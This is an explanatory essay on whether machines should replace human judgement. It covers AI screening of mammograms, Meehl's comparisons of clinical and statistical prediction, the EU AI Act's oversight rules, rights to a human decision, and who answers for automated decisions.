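# Do human slowness and fatigue justify replacing human judgement with machine judgement?

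## The argument from human limits, step by step

Psychologists, lawyers and doctors have argued for decades over whether formulas and computer programs should take over judgements that people now make. In this debate, judgement means reaching a conclusion about a case that no agreed rule settles in advance, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour or whether a borrower will repay. One common argument for giving such work to machines starts from the premise that people are slow, get tired, and may judge the same case differently from one another.

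In breast screening, a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) may start the day with a long list of mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Almost all of them are normal. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, puts the share at around 97%, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, and programmes across Europe still have every mammogram read twice. By the hundredth examination of the shift, the radiologist has seen perhaps three that deserved a closer look and is probably tired. A program would process the hundredth image exactly as it processed the first.

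As a set of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. People judge slowly, tire as they work, and judge like cases differently.
2. Machines are fast, do not tire, and treat like cases alike.
3. So machines judge better than people.
4. So machines should decide in people's place.

In 2024 the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, named a broader version of this argument the "Awful Human Argument". It adds bias, emotion and mental shortcuts to the list of human faults. They don't accept it, but they cite people who do, including three authors who subtitled an article on predicting crime "Algorithms Are Color Blind and Never Tire".

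The argument is incomplete. Getting from the first two lines to the third requires assuming that slowness, tiredness and variation cause most of what goes wrong in human judgement, and that machines have no equally serious faults of their own. Reaching the fourth line also requires assuming that no other remedy for the human limits would work as well, and that whoever judges best should decide.

### What a machine gains on each limit

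A machine's advantage in speed differs in kind from its advantage in consistency, although people tend to mention the corresponding human limits together. Only some of these advantages have much to do with being right.

Faster judgement means more cases handled and shorter waits. If a program can sort a day's mammograms in minutes, women get their results sooner, though no single reading becomes more accurate. Speed does improve the decision itself when a late answer is worth less, as in the extreme case of an incoming missile. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organisations, argues that the technology appeals to managers even when its accuracy is imperfect, because it reduces the effort spent on attention, search and coordination. That is a good reason to buy the software, but it doesn't support line 3.

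Stamina means that the program misses the same share of cancers at five in the afternoon as at nine in the morning, provided the images are similar. The value of this depends on how much people's performance declines over those hours, and researchers disagree about that. A program that doesn't tire may still get worse for other reasons, such as a change in the hospital's X-ray equipment. Jonas Muff, chief executive of Vara, says that even the best model's performance can shift once it leaves the controlled conditions of a study. Vara therefore runs a monitoring system alongside its product, which tracks changes in mammography hardware and daily performance and returns a clinic to full human reading when the signals move outside set limits.

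A fixed formula has the advantage of consistency, since it always gives the same answer for the same facts. Two radiologists may read the same scan differently, and one radiologist may read it differently on different days. Psychologists call this unwanted variation noise. Noise is partly a problem of fairness, because a patient's result shouldn't depend on who was on duty. The advantage is smaller for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question in different ways. Any program can also treat similar cases differently if they look different in its data.

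People can also weigh only a handful of considerations at once. According to a Knowable Magazine article on radiology, AI can examine every pixel of an image and compare it with all the others it has encountered. But a machine can use only what somebody recorded, and a doctor may remember something the patient said that never went into the file. Solove and Matsumi argue that turning the details of a life into quantifiable data loses essential information, and that decisions based on such data drift towards whatever is easy to count.

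### Substitution, decision support and oversight

Line 4 of the argument recommends substitution, in which the machine's output settles the case and no person considers it first. This already happens. In September 2026 Vara announced a European safety certification for what it calls autonomous triage. A clinic can report a screening examination as normal without any radiologist reading it if the system classifies it as clearly normal. At least one radiologist still reads each of the others. In a separate post Vara describes this kind of AI as working in place of a radiologist rather than alongside one. The US Food and Drug Administration had already authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, according to the University of Iowa's *FDA’s first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018). IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) without a person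 interpreting the results.

With decision support, the machine advises and a person decides. At Kettering General Hospital in England, an AI tool analyses a patient's scan for signs of lung cancer, and the radiology team then assesses whether it needs further investigation. In NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early*, one of the hospital's consultant radiographers says the tool boosts confidence in the clinician's final judgement and does not replace human expertise. The hospital also uses the tool to move the most urgent-looking scans to the front of the queue, so it influences when the team looks at a scan as well as what they think of it.

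Human oversight means that a person watches or reviews machine decisions and can stop or change them. Utah is running a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for drugs that a patient already takes. Doctors review its decisions during the first phase, but "the AI is still doing all the work", the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The doctors' job in Utah is to catch mistakes in a conclusion the AI has already reached, whereas the radiology team at Kettering reaches the conclusion itself, with advice.

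The European Union's AI Act will require oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the people in charge to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. They need a "stop" button or something similar. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The legal term is wider than the Utah example, since it also covers systems that only make recommendations.

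An arrangement can move from oversight to substitution while the software stays the same. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, as Medical Economics (2026) reports, and after that the system may handle renewals in that class by itself. Oversight and substitution can also exist together at different levels. Vara says that its monitoring system provides the human oversight that the AI Act will demand. People there monitor the system's overall performance, but no radiologist sees the scans that the AI clears. A woman whose scan was cleared this way might reasonably feel that it had not had human oversight.

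### Where the argument has gaps

A judge that never tires can still be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rested radiologist misses 8 cancers in every 100 and a tired one misses 12. A program that misses 15 all day is worse than the radiologist at every hour, even though it never tires. If the program misses only 5, it is better at every hour, and the case for using it doesn't need to mention fatigue. Support for line 3 comes from a direct comparison of errors, of the kind psychologists have made between formulas and experts. Tiredness can help explain the result of that comparison, but it can't replace the comparison.

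Consistency has the same weakness, and it can make matters worse. Solove and Matsumi point out that a biased machine applies its bias to every case, at a scale no person could reach, whereas human inconsistency can soften the harm. A prejudiced recruiter harms only the applicants that recruiter sees. If a thousand employers screen applicants with the same prejudiced program, applicants face the same prejudice at all of them. Defenders of machines fairly reply that people can find and repair a consistent fault, but this assumes that somebody is looking for the fault and has the power to change the program.

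The argument also ignores other ways of dealing with a human limit. If the invented program missed 10 cancers in 100, it would beat the tired radiologist but lose to the rested one. The clinic could give the late scans to the machine, but it would do better still by ending the shift earlier. That would cost money and require more radiologists, and Vara, which has a product to sell, stresses that their numbers are shrinking. The choice then depends on price and staffing, which is a much weaker conclusion than that machines should decide.

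Other limits have remedies too. Written criteria reduce variation between judges, and checklists and decision support help with memory. Speed is harder to remedy, because more staff can get through a longer list but can't make a single human decision any faster. The case for substitution is therefore strongest where a decision must be made within seconds.

Breast screening already uses a second reader as a remedy, and a second reader can help even when the machine is the better judge. In Knowable Magazine, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of the lung nodules (small growths) on chest scans, compared with 90% for radiologists. He argues that the tool should not replace radiologists, because they would spot some of the 5% it missed.

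How much a radiologist adds to the tool depends on whether they miss the same nodules. Out of 1,000 nodules, the tool misses 50 and the radiologist, working alone, misses 100. If their misses are unrelated, the radiologist catches 45 of the tool's 50, and together they miss only 5. If they both fail on the same faint nodules, the radiologist might catch none of the 50 and add only expense. Their separate detection rates, 95% and 90%, are the same in both cases. A second reader can also raise false alarms, even when their misses are unrelated to the tool's.

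Finally, accuracy may not be the only basis for choosing between human and machine judgement. When Utah's trial began, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, which has an interest in the matter, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". Solove and Matsumi make the point more sharply with an example from criminal law. Whether a defendant committed the crime has a correct answer, so it makes sense to ask who gets it right more often, but how long the sentence should be has no such answer because it depends on what one thinks punishment is for. An algorithm may predict whether the offender will commit another crime, but that doesn't settle how much the prediction should count.

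Defenders of machine judgement have a reply, which the legal scholar Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls the Better Decision Argument. Humans also violate every principle that seems to demand a human decision-maker, such as freedom from bias or respect for dignity. An official can treat a claimant as a number just as easily as a computer can. On this view, these principles support a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, and if the machine falls short, engineers should improve it. People still choose the values, but they do so earlier, when they design the system.

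It's a strong reply, but Cox objects that it assumes we know what "better" means. In Cox's example, a self-driving car must hit either one person or five. Even with plenty of time and sensor data good enough to predict almost exactly how much harm each course would do, the engineer might not know whether the car ought to turn. Philosophers call this normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do rather than about the facts, and faster processing doesn't reduce it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues similarly that, in companies, AI may lift some constraints on managers without changing the task of setting objectives. It also says that a manager's intuition is no reason, by itself, to reject an accurate recommendation, and that human approval doesn't make a decision right.

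People who have considered these gaps tend to take one of three positions. Some would let machines decide wherever they are more accurate, because they think the other remedies cost too much or achieve too little. Some would keep decisions with people, at least those that seriously affect someone's life, because such decisions involve value judgements and somebody has to answer for them. Others would divide the work. One way is to keep the machine as an adviser, as *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) urges for medicine. The other is deferral, in which the machine decides some cases and passes the rest to people, as in Vara's screening system.

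## The case for letting machines decide

The strongest evidence for machine judgement concerns accuracy and has little to do with tiredness. Since the 1920s, researchers have had people and formulas predict the same events and counted which was right more often. The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and both his critics and his followers have largely kept his framing of the question since.

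### Meehl's contest

Meehl compared two ways of using facts about a person to predict what will happen, such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. In what he called the clinical method, a psychologist, parole board or admissions committee thinks the facts over, perhaps in a meeting. In mechanical prediction, a fixed formula, table or program combines them. The facts can be of any kind, including a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. The comparison concerns only how to combine the facts, so a formula that predicts better may still depend on people to supply every one of them.

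A fair comparison gives the human judge and the formula the same facts and tests the formula on new cases. A formula fitted to one group of prisoners will partly fit chance patterns in that group, so its success with the same group proves little. Meehl restated these conditions in the journal *Science* in 1989, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust.

An early comparison of human and mechanical prediction was about parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count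 at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the count covered everyone. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives figures that favour the count a little more. Of the men it marked as likely violators, 51% did violate parole, compared with 30% and 51% of those marked by two psychiatrists.

Later studies gave the human judges more information. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted new students' grades from their school record and an aptitude score. The counsellors had both numbers, along with further tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades as well as the equation did, but were less accurate for men.

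M. P. Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia found a much wider gap between a scale's predictions and those of psychiatrists. The scale added up 30 ratings, many of them impressionistic, including a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an "oral" or "anal" character in Freud's sense. Across the 343 patients, the scale correctly predicted which of five outcomes a patient would have about 81% of the time, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists. Because the scale used the same kind of evidence as the psychiatrists, its advantage came from how it combined that evidence.

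By 1954 Meehl had about 20 studies comparing people's judgements with a formula's. He counted one as a win for the clinicians, but its statistics later turned out to be inflated, and Grove and Meehl count it as a tie. In all the others the formula did at least as well as the people.

### What the reviews found

In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published an analysis of 136 studies that compared human judgement with formulas. The tasks ranged from diagnosing types of jaundice to predicting business failures and football results. Grove's team counted a difference only if it was large enough to matter, roughly the gap between being right 50% of the time and 60%. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, people did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the remaining 64.

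Grove had hoped that the eight exceptions would point to a field where clinicians excel, but the eight had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. People had more information than the formula in most of the 136 studies, and they never had less. Experience and professional training made little difference to how well people did against the formula.

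Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006. Recht reports that of the 48 predictions they compiled, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician.

A formula is rarely worse than a person, but in Grove's collection it was clearly better less than half the time, which is a slightly weaker result than enthusiasts sometimes claim. Where accuracy is equal, the choice depends on cost, and Grove and Meehl would favour the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But Grove and Meehl also give a counterexample from the 1990s, when an automated report on a personality test cost about $30 per patient, while a clinician earning $30 an hour usually needed 10 to 40 minutes.

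### Why a copy of the judge can beat the judge

The formulas succeed partly because people are bad at weighing several facts at once. Grove and Meehl compare the task to shopping, where nobody wants the cashier to look at a full basket and guess the total. People also apply their own standards unevenly, which is why tiredness is relevant. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested how much this unevenness matters by building formulas that copied individual judges.

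1. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. They worked from the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI.
2. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights, one per scale, that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings. He made no use of the patients' actual diagnoses at this stage.
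3. He applied the weights to every patient. This gave the ratings that the psychologist would have produced by following the same policy every time.
4. He compared the psychologist's ratings and the copy's ratings with the diagnoses.

The copy was more accurate than the original for 25 of the 29 psychologists. Copies fitted to half of the patients were more accurate than their originals on the other half just as often, and copies fitted to only a tenth were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. Goldberg attributes this to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, which make the same clinician rate the same profile differently. These random errors can only reduce accuracy, and the copy applies the clinician's policy without them.

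The improvement was small, and Goldberg's algebra explains why. He measured accuracy as a correlation, which is 0 if the ratings have nothing to do with the diagnoses and 1 if they match perfectly:

- accuracy of the copy = G × Rₑ
- accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weights predict the diagnoses, and G measures how closely the judge's policy agrees with those weights. Rₛ measures how consistently the judge follows the policy. C measures whether the judge's departures from the policy help predict what the best weights don't.

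For the typical psychologist, G (how well the psychologist's policy matched the best one) was 0.68, Rₑ (how predictable the outcome was) was 0.46, Rₛ (how consistently the psychologist followed the policy) was 0.77 and C (how much the departures from the policy tracked the outcome) was 0.08. Following the policy unevenly lowered accuracy by about 0.072, but the departures raised it by about 0.046, so some of them reflected real insight. That gain was smaller than the loss, and the statistical copy of the psychologist was slightly more accurate than the psychologist, at 0.31 against 0.28.

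*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies that made this comparison, covering 52 tasks from diagnosing heart disease to forecasting hail. The model copying the judge did better than the judge on 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 against novices, mostly students, and 0.03 against experts, which is too small to distinguish reliably from no gain. This evidence gives a modest reason to replace an experienced professional.

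A formula that copies a judge also repeats the judge's mistakes. If a psychologist gives too much weight to one scale, the formula will do so for every patient. Formulas built from recorded outcomes do better. One that added three MMPI scales and subtracted two others correlated 0.44 with the diagnoses of Goldberg's patients. Goldberg therefore recommended copying judges only where nobody has reliable records of outcomes.

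Goldberg also found that people could remedy inconsistency by averaging their ratings. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, higher than the typical copy, and a copy of the average did no better. But 29 people must then judge every case.

Dawes took the case for simple formulas further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which defends formulas that give every fact equal weight. His examples include one for choosing the Denver police's bullets. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had already argued that even randomly chosen weights predict about as well as weights copied from a judge. If so, much of the benefit comes from choosing sensible facts and treating them the same way every time. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein later developed this theme in their book *Noise*. In Grove's analysis, however, weighted formulas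 did better than unweighted sums of raw scores.

### The broken leg

Many clinicians reply that statistics describe groups, while a clinician has to deal with one person. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose a revolver with one live round in its six chambers or a revolver with five. He still has every reason to choose the first. They concede that it can be hard to decide which group a person belongs to. Meehl's own chance of dying within a year was one figure for a white man of 75, but it rose after adding his damaged heart valve and fell after adding his daily five-mile walk. Each figure was correct for its group, and no formula can determine which group to use.

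Meehl himself raised a harder objection. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, based on his occupation, age and past habits. The researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would now ignore the formula. Researchers leave facts like this out of formulas because each one is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they may affect a good number of people. A person judging the case can notice such a fact even though the formula leaves it out.

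Grove and Meehl use arithmetic to test whether clinicians are right to overrule a formula. In an invented example, a clinician and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction for the same 1,000 cases and agree on 900. They are equally accurate on those 900, and exactly one of them is right in each of the other 100. If the clinician is right in 60 of those, the clinician finishes 20 ahead. But studies almost always find clinicians no more accurate than the formula, so clinicians must be wrong in at least half of the cases where they disagree with it. People tend to remember the times they correctly spotted an exception and forget the times they saw one that wasn't there.

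The cinema example also makes clinicians' judgement look better than it is, because a hip cast is easy to see and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans. A parole board that overrides a formula because a prisoner seems to have changed may be wrong both about the change and about whether such a change prevents crime.

This arithmetic covers all disagreements together, including some that have nothing to do with rare facts, where the clinician may just have weighed the ordinary ones badly. Overrides for good, specific reasons might therefore be right more often than not, with their value hidden by the ordinary errors. Grove and Meehl admit this, and also that stopping such overrides could make clinicians worse. They suggest teaching clinicians to trust the formula in general and to override it only for something as clear as a broken leg. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested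 the idea.

They reject the suggestion that a clinician can simply use both methods. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the committee predicts failure, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant, so it must know which prediction to trust.

### When the result holds

Recht argues that the formula wins almost automatically because of how Meehl set up the comparison. There are only a few possible outcomes, the facts are in a form a machine can read, and the scores are averages over many cases.

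Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. Someone working only from the records can't tell them apart, so they must make the same prediction for all 100. If the score is the share of correct answers, the best prediction is that nobody will reoffend, which is right 70 times. If forecasters give probabilities and lose points for the squared distance from what happened, the best forecast is 30% for everyone. Under either score, the best answer depends only on the scoring rule and on how often people with that record reoffend. A table of these rates for every possible record is a statistical formula. Nobody knows the rates in advance, so they are estimated from past cases. If the future resembles the past, the formula will come close to the best possible score.

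Recht calls this a "rigged game", because choosing the score also settles which method is best. The evidence still matters, though, because his derivation covers only people who have the same facts as the formula. In most of Grove's studies, the people had more facts, so a counsellor with an interview and an eight-page form could still have beaten an equation with two numbers. It took experiments to show that the extra facts seldom helped.

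Separating clearly normal mammograms from the rest and predicting whether a borrower will repay both fit Recht's conditions well, but many other judgements don't. Deciding what is wrong in a patient's life, or what to ask next, isn't a choice from a short list, and Meehl considered clinicians indispensable for such open-ended questions.

Machines still need facts in a form they can read, but this excludes less than it once did. Meehl noted in 1986 that computers could barely recognise printed characters. Language models can now process a patient's entire electronic record, though someone may still have to notice the patient's expression and write it down.

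Judging decisions by their average results suits a hospital or bank that handles thousands of cases. Recht points out that people care more about their own case than about the average, and that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that aren't scored. Defenders of formulas can fairly reply that a patient facing an operation would still want to know how often it works.

Formulas also go out of date. Recht notes that technology companies retrain their prediction systems constantly, but medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their accuracy within a few years. Grove and Meehl argue that changes in the world mislead clinicians too, since their habits also come from past cases. They recommend regular checks, and the argument for machines depends on somebody carrying them out.

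Where one of these conditions fails, Meehl's evidence favours neither the machine nor people. A doctor facing a disease nobody has recorded before has no formula to consult and no track record to show that the doctor's own guess is any good.

### The right to a better decision

Grove and Meehl consider it unethical to use the less accurate method for predictions that decide who goes free or who gets into university. They reject the complaint that statistics are cold, arguing that a doctor who chooses penicillin because studies favour it can still be kind to the patient, and that a practitioner who prefers a worse method because it feels warmer is putting their own comfort first. Robert Holt, who had criticised Meehl's position for decades, conceded in 1986 that it was foolish, and at times unethical, for clinicians to believe they could predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer.

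Legal scholars have since turned this into an argument about rights. According to this Better Decision Argument, people are owed the better decision rather than a human one. Cox, who disputes the argument, names Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese among its defenders and explains Huq's reasoning in detail.

Huq argues that because designers have already built human choices into the machine, those who object to it really want human judgement at a particular moment, after the machine has classified someone. Human judgement at that point would not remove every unfairness, he argues, because some measures of equal treatment conflict mathematically, which limits officials as much as programs. It may not protect dignity either, since a hurried official may barely glance at a file, while a program can take account of everything in it within seconds. Someone waiting for a benefit payment may be better served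 by a quick answer than by a sympathetic one. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has similarly argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

The broken-leg example also applies to self-driving cars. A human driver may cope with a kangaroo on the road better than a car whose designers never thought of kangaroos. On Huq's reasoning, the car may still be the better choice overall if kangaroos are rare enough.

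Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, one that takes account of due process, privacy and equality as well as accuracy, but he would not let machines make decisions that depend on moral judgement. Cox doubts that this exception is secure now that language models can imitate moral reasoning. Where Huq's right applied, someone refused a benefit could not demand a fresh decision from an official, but could challenge the system by showing that it works badly across the cases it decides.

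## The case for keeping decisions with people

Many governments would give a person judged by a program a fresh decision from an official, even if the official is no more accurate. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed such a right. Some proposals would let people contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer. Others would let them opt out of machine decisions or would bar machines from making certain decisions.

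European law has restricted automated judgements about people since 1978, when France barred its courts from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on an automatic profile of their personality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found little record of the concerns behind the earlier European rules, so he looked for a justification himself. He concluded that none supports a general right to a human decision. Several still have force in particular cases, and most don't depend on people being more accurate than machines.

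### Choosing the aim

In the studies Meehl reviewed, people had already chosen what to predict, such as college grades or parole violations, and which facts to record. Critics of machine judgement regard those choices as a large part of judging.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the case for keeping decisions with people in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s, he had written ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was alarmed that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. His book distinguishes deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on values that people acquire by living a human life.

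Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knew how to make a computer wise. Better computers could in principle overcome that objection. But he also thought it wrong to hand over some tasks, including a judge's and a psychiatrist's, however well the computer performed, because people in trouble need someone who can recognise their experience as human. This view is hard to refute because no test result counts against it, but it is also hard to defend to anyone who doesn't already share it.

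In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgement from "reckoning", his term for calculation with data, which he grants machines do extremely well. He reserves "judgement" for careful thought by someone who is committed to the world the data describe and takes responsibility for getting it right. Suppose a blood test shows a potassium level that should have stopped the patient's heart, but the patient is sitting up reading. The doctor doubts the number because the doctor is concerned with the patient, whereas a program that only reckons can compare the number only with other numbers.

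Engineers can give a program those other numbers, such as the patient's pulse, and a current language model might well flag the result as implausible. Under Smith's definition this still wouldn't be judgement, because nothing matters to the program. The patient may reasonably care more about whether the error is caught than about whether catching it counts as judgement.

Solove and Matsumi make a more practical argument that doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. They imagine a law school that programs its admissions system to find students who will pass the bar exam and get a well-paid job. The system could overlook applicants who would struggle with the exam but eventually pass, those who would do well with better teaching, and those who would become journalists or take low-paid public interest work. Even if all its predictions were correct, the school would have admitted the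 wrong students if it valued these careers.

Those who favour keeping decisions with people also argue that the predicted outcome may depend on the decision itself. Whether a prisoner reoffends depends partly on the sentence, including the education and company the prisoner finds inside. A score that treats reoffending as a fixed trait leaves out the effect the judge can have on it.

Huq's point that designers build human choices into the machine applies here too. A school that wants to admit future journalists can say so in advance, and an open choice made once may be fairer than a private choice by each admissions officer. But he would not use machines where no measurable outcome tracks what people care about, which might be true of employee performance.

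Huq would allow machines to make the predictions that feed into bail and sentencing, leaving the moral question to the judge. Solove and Matsumi argue that this division is unstable, because a precise score for the risk of reoffending distracts from the question of how much that risk should matter.

These arguments give little support for human judgement where people agree on the aim. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and returned to human choices with a far lower hit rate. There is little disagreement that defective pipes are worth finding. The change reduced accuracy, and it's hard to see how it improved judgement.

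### Reasons, and a chance to answer them

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one person took the trouble to look into the result. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Someone in Taylor's position might want to know why she was refused and to tell somebody that the record is wrong.

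Cox distinguishes an explanation that describes what produced a decision from one that justifies the decision by showing why it is right. People who demand reasons usually want the two to match. If an agency tells a claimant that she earned too much, but its program really relied on her address, earning less won't help her next time, and she has no way to know that she has grounds for a complaint.

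Modern programs often make decisions that are hard to explain accurately. Their rules may be too numerous and entangled for anyone to follow. Even when an engineer can identify a pattern that a program uses, it may be impossible to say why the pattern should matter. Developers can build a second, simpler program to explain the first, but its explanation is only an approximation.

The usual reply is that people make up their explanations afterwards. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and almost all denied that position had influenced them. Huq adds that other people's minds are black boxes too, yet courts have rules for testing what witnesses say. Investigators can test a program by changing one fact and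 running it again, whereas an official who reconsiders a case remembers the first decision.

Cox's own objection is more surprising, because it applies even to a conscientious judge who knows exactly why they reached a decision. Her example runs as follows:

1. A driverless car is heading out of control towards a crowded junction. Turner, a security researcher, hacks into it and forces it to turn right, where it hits a cyclist named Primo. Primo sues.
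2. The judge is torn between two views of the law. On one, Turner must pay, because the need to save others doesn't excuse using Primo's body as a means. On the other, saving the public is a complete defence. The judge gives each view a 50% chance of being correct, and each treats the opposite ruling as an obvious and serious mistake.
3. Since nothing favours either side, it is rational to toss a coin. The coin favours Turner.
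4. A ruling that Turner had a complete defence has a 50% chance of being right. A ruling that says the same but admits to the coin has no chance, because both views agree that the case is not a toss-up.
5. A judge who wants to do the right thing therefore leaves out the coin, and the published reasons are not the ones that settled the case.

Cox argues that the same happens if the judge breaks the tie by asking who can better bear the loss, and in many cases where the judge leans towards one view. She concludes that the demand for matching explanations is no reason to prefer people in the hard cases where explanations seem most important.

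That is persuasive about explanations as reports of what went on in someone's head, but published reasons also have other uses. The next person in Turner's position can learn from the ruling what to expect, and Primo can attack specific reasons on appeal, even though the judge reached the ruling by tossing a coin. A language model can also write reasons that serve these purposes, so this doesn't restore the argument for keeping decisions with people.

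Writing the reasons can change the decision. Cox describes a judge who is sure how a case should end but finds that the opinion "won't write", because the judge's views on the separate issues don't lead to that result. A referee who starts from a finished draft may never run into this difficulty.

Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals would spare referees much of the writing. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes the journalist Todd Feathers's description of it. An AI tool would analyse the hearing transcript and documents and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and a human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The referee would still legally make the decision, but perhaps nobody would have worked through the reasons for it.

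Taylor's wish to be heard is a separate matter. Huq doubts that people have a claim to a human listener for its own sake. A hearing can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger goes over a person's failings and may come to dislike that person. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener reflects present habits. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, also suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade over time.

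He also warns that a human reviewer may overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. His example is federal sentencing in the United States. After the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from the sentencing guidelines, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. This supports his warning less than it seems to, because it shows that sentences varied more, not that more of them were wrong.

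In Taylor's case the reviewer needed only a fact that the program lacked, not better judgement. Huq takes her case seriously, but thinks a general right to human review might do more harm than good in the long run. He would rather let people challenge how well the whole system works, which would do little for her. A background check that wrongly flags one applicant in 10,000 would pass almost any such test and still leave that applicant without a home. Huq acknowledges that agencies may save money by leaving bad records uncorrected. A right to have someone check a disputed fact costs much less than a right to have them judge the whole case again.

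### Who answers for the decision

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap. People normally hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine's faulty parts and an operator responsible for using it carelessly, because they can know how the machine will behave and can control it. But a machine that learns in use changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so its maker can't predict what it will do and its operator can't fully control it. It would be unfair to blame either of them, and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has made a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

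The responsibility gap is narrower for programs that developers train, test and then leave unchanged. A hospital that lets such a program clear scans can't know which cancers the program will miss, but it can estimate how many. The hospital has chosen to accept those misses and can be asked to defend that choice.

The main reply to Matthias is that an institution can answer for its machines. The law already makes employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes, even when the employer did nothing wrong. When a program makes a mistake, a hospital or benefits agency can likewise pay compensation, apologise, reopen the case and fix the program. Perhaps no individual deserves blame, but the same is often true when a tired radiologist makes an honest mistake.

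Institutions don't always accept this role, though. Solove and Matsumi compare automated decisions to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. People choose the program's goals and data and then become "invisible and unaccountable" behind it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing had used COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its developer treated how it worked as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to use the score, but not as the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely remain in the community. Loomis still couldn't see how the program had weighed the facts about him.

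Adding a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem, and it can create a new unfairness. The Nevada referee who signs a bad ruling after five minutes is easy to blame, though the agency chose the tool and the pace of work. A wrongly refused claimant needs an office with the power and the duty to reopen the case. This is a reason to have people answer for decisions that machines have made, but a much weaker reason to have people make every decision.

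### What slowness is good for

Some institutions slow decisions down on purpose, so the speed of machines is not always an advantage. An appeal gives the losing side time to find a mistake. A second opinion gives a patient time to ask questions, and perhaps to decide against an operation that both surgeons recommend. Shoppers in the European Union generally have 14 days to cancel an online purchase in case they change their minds.

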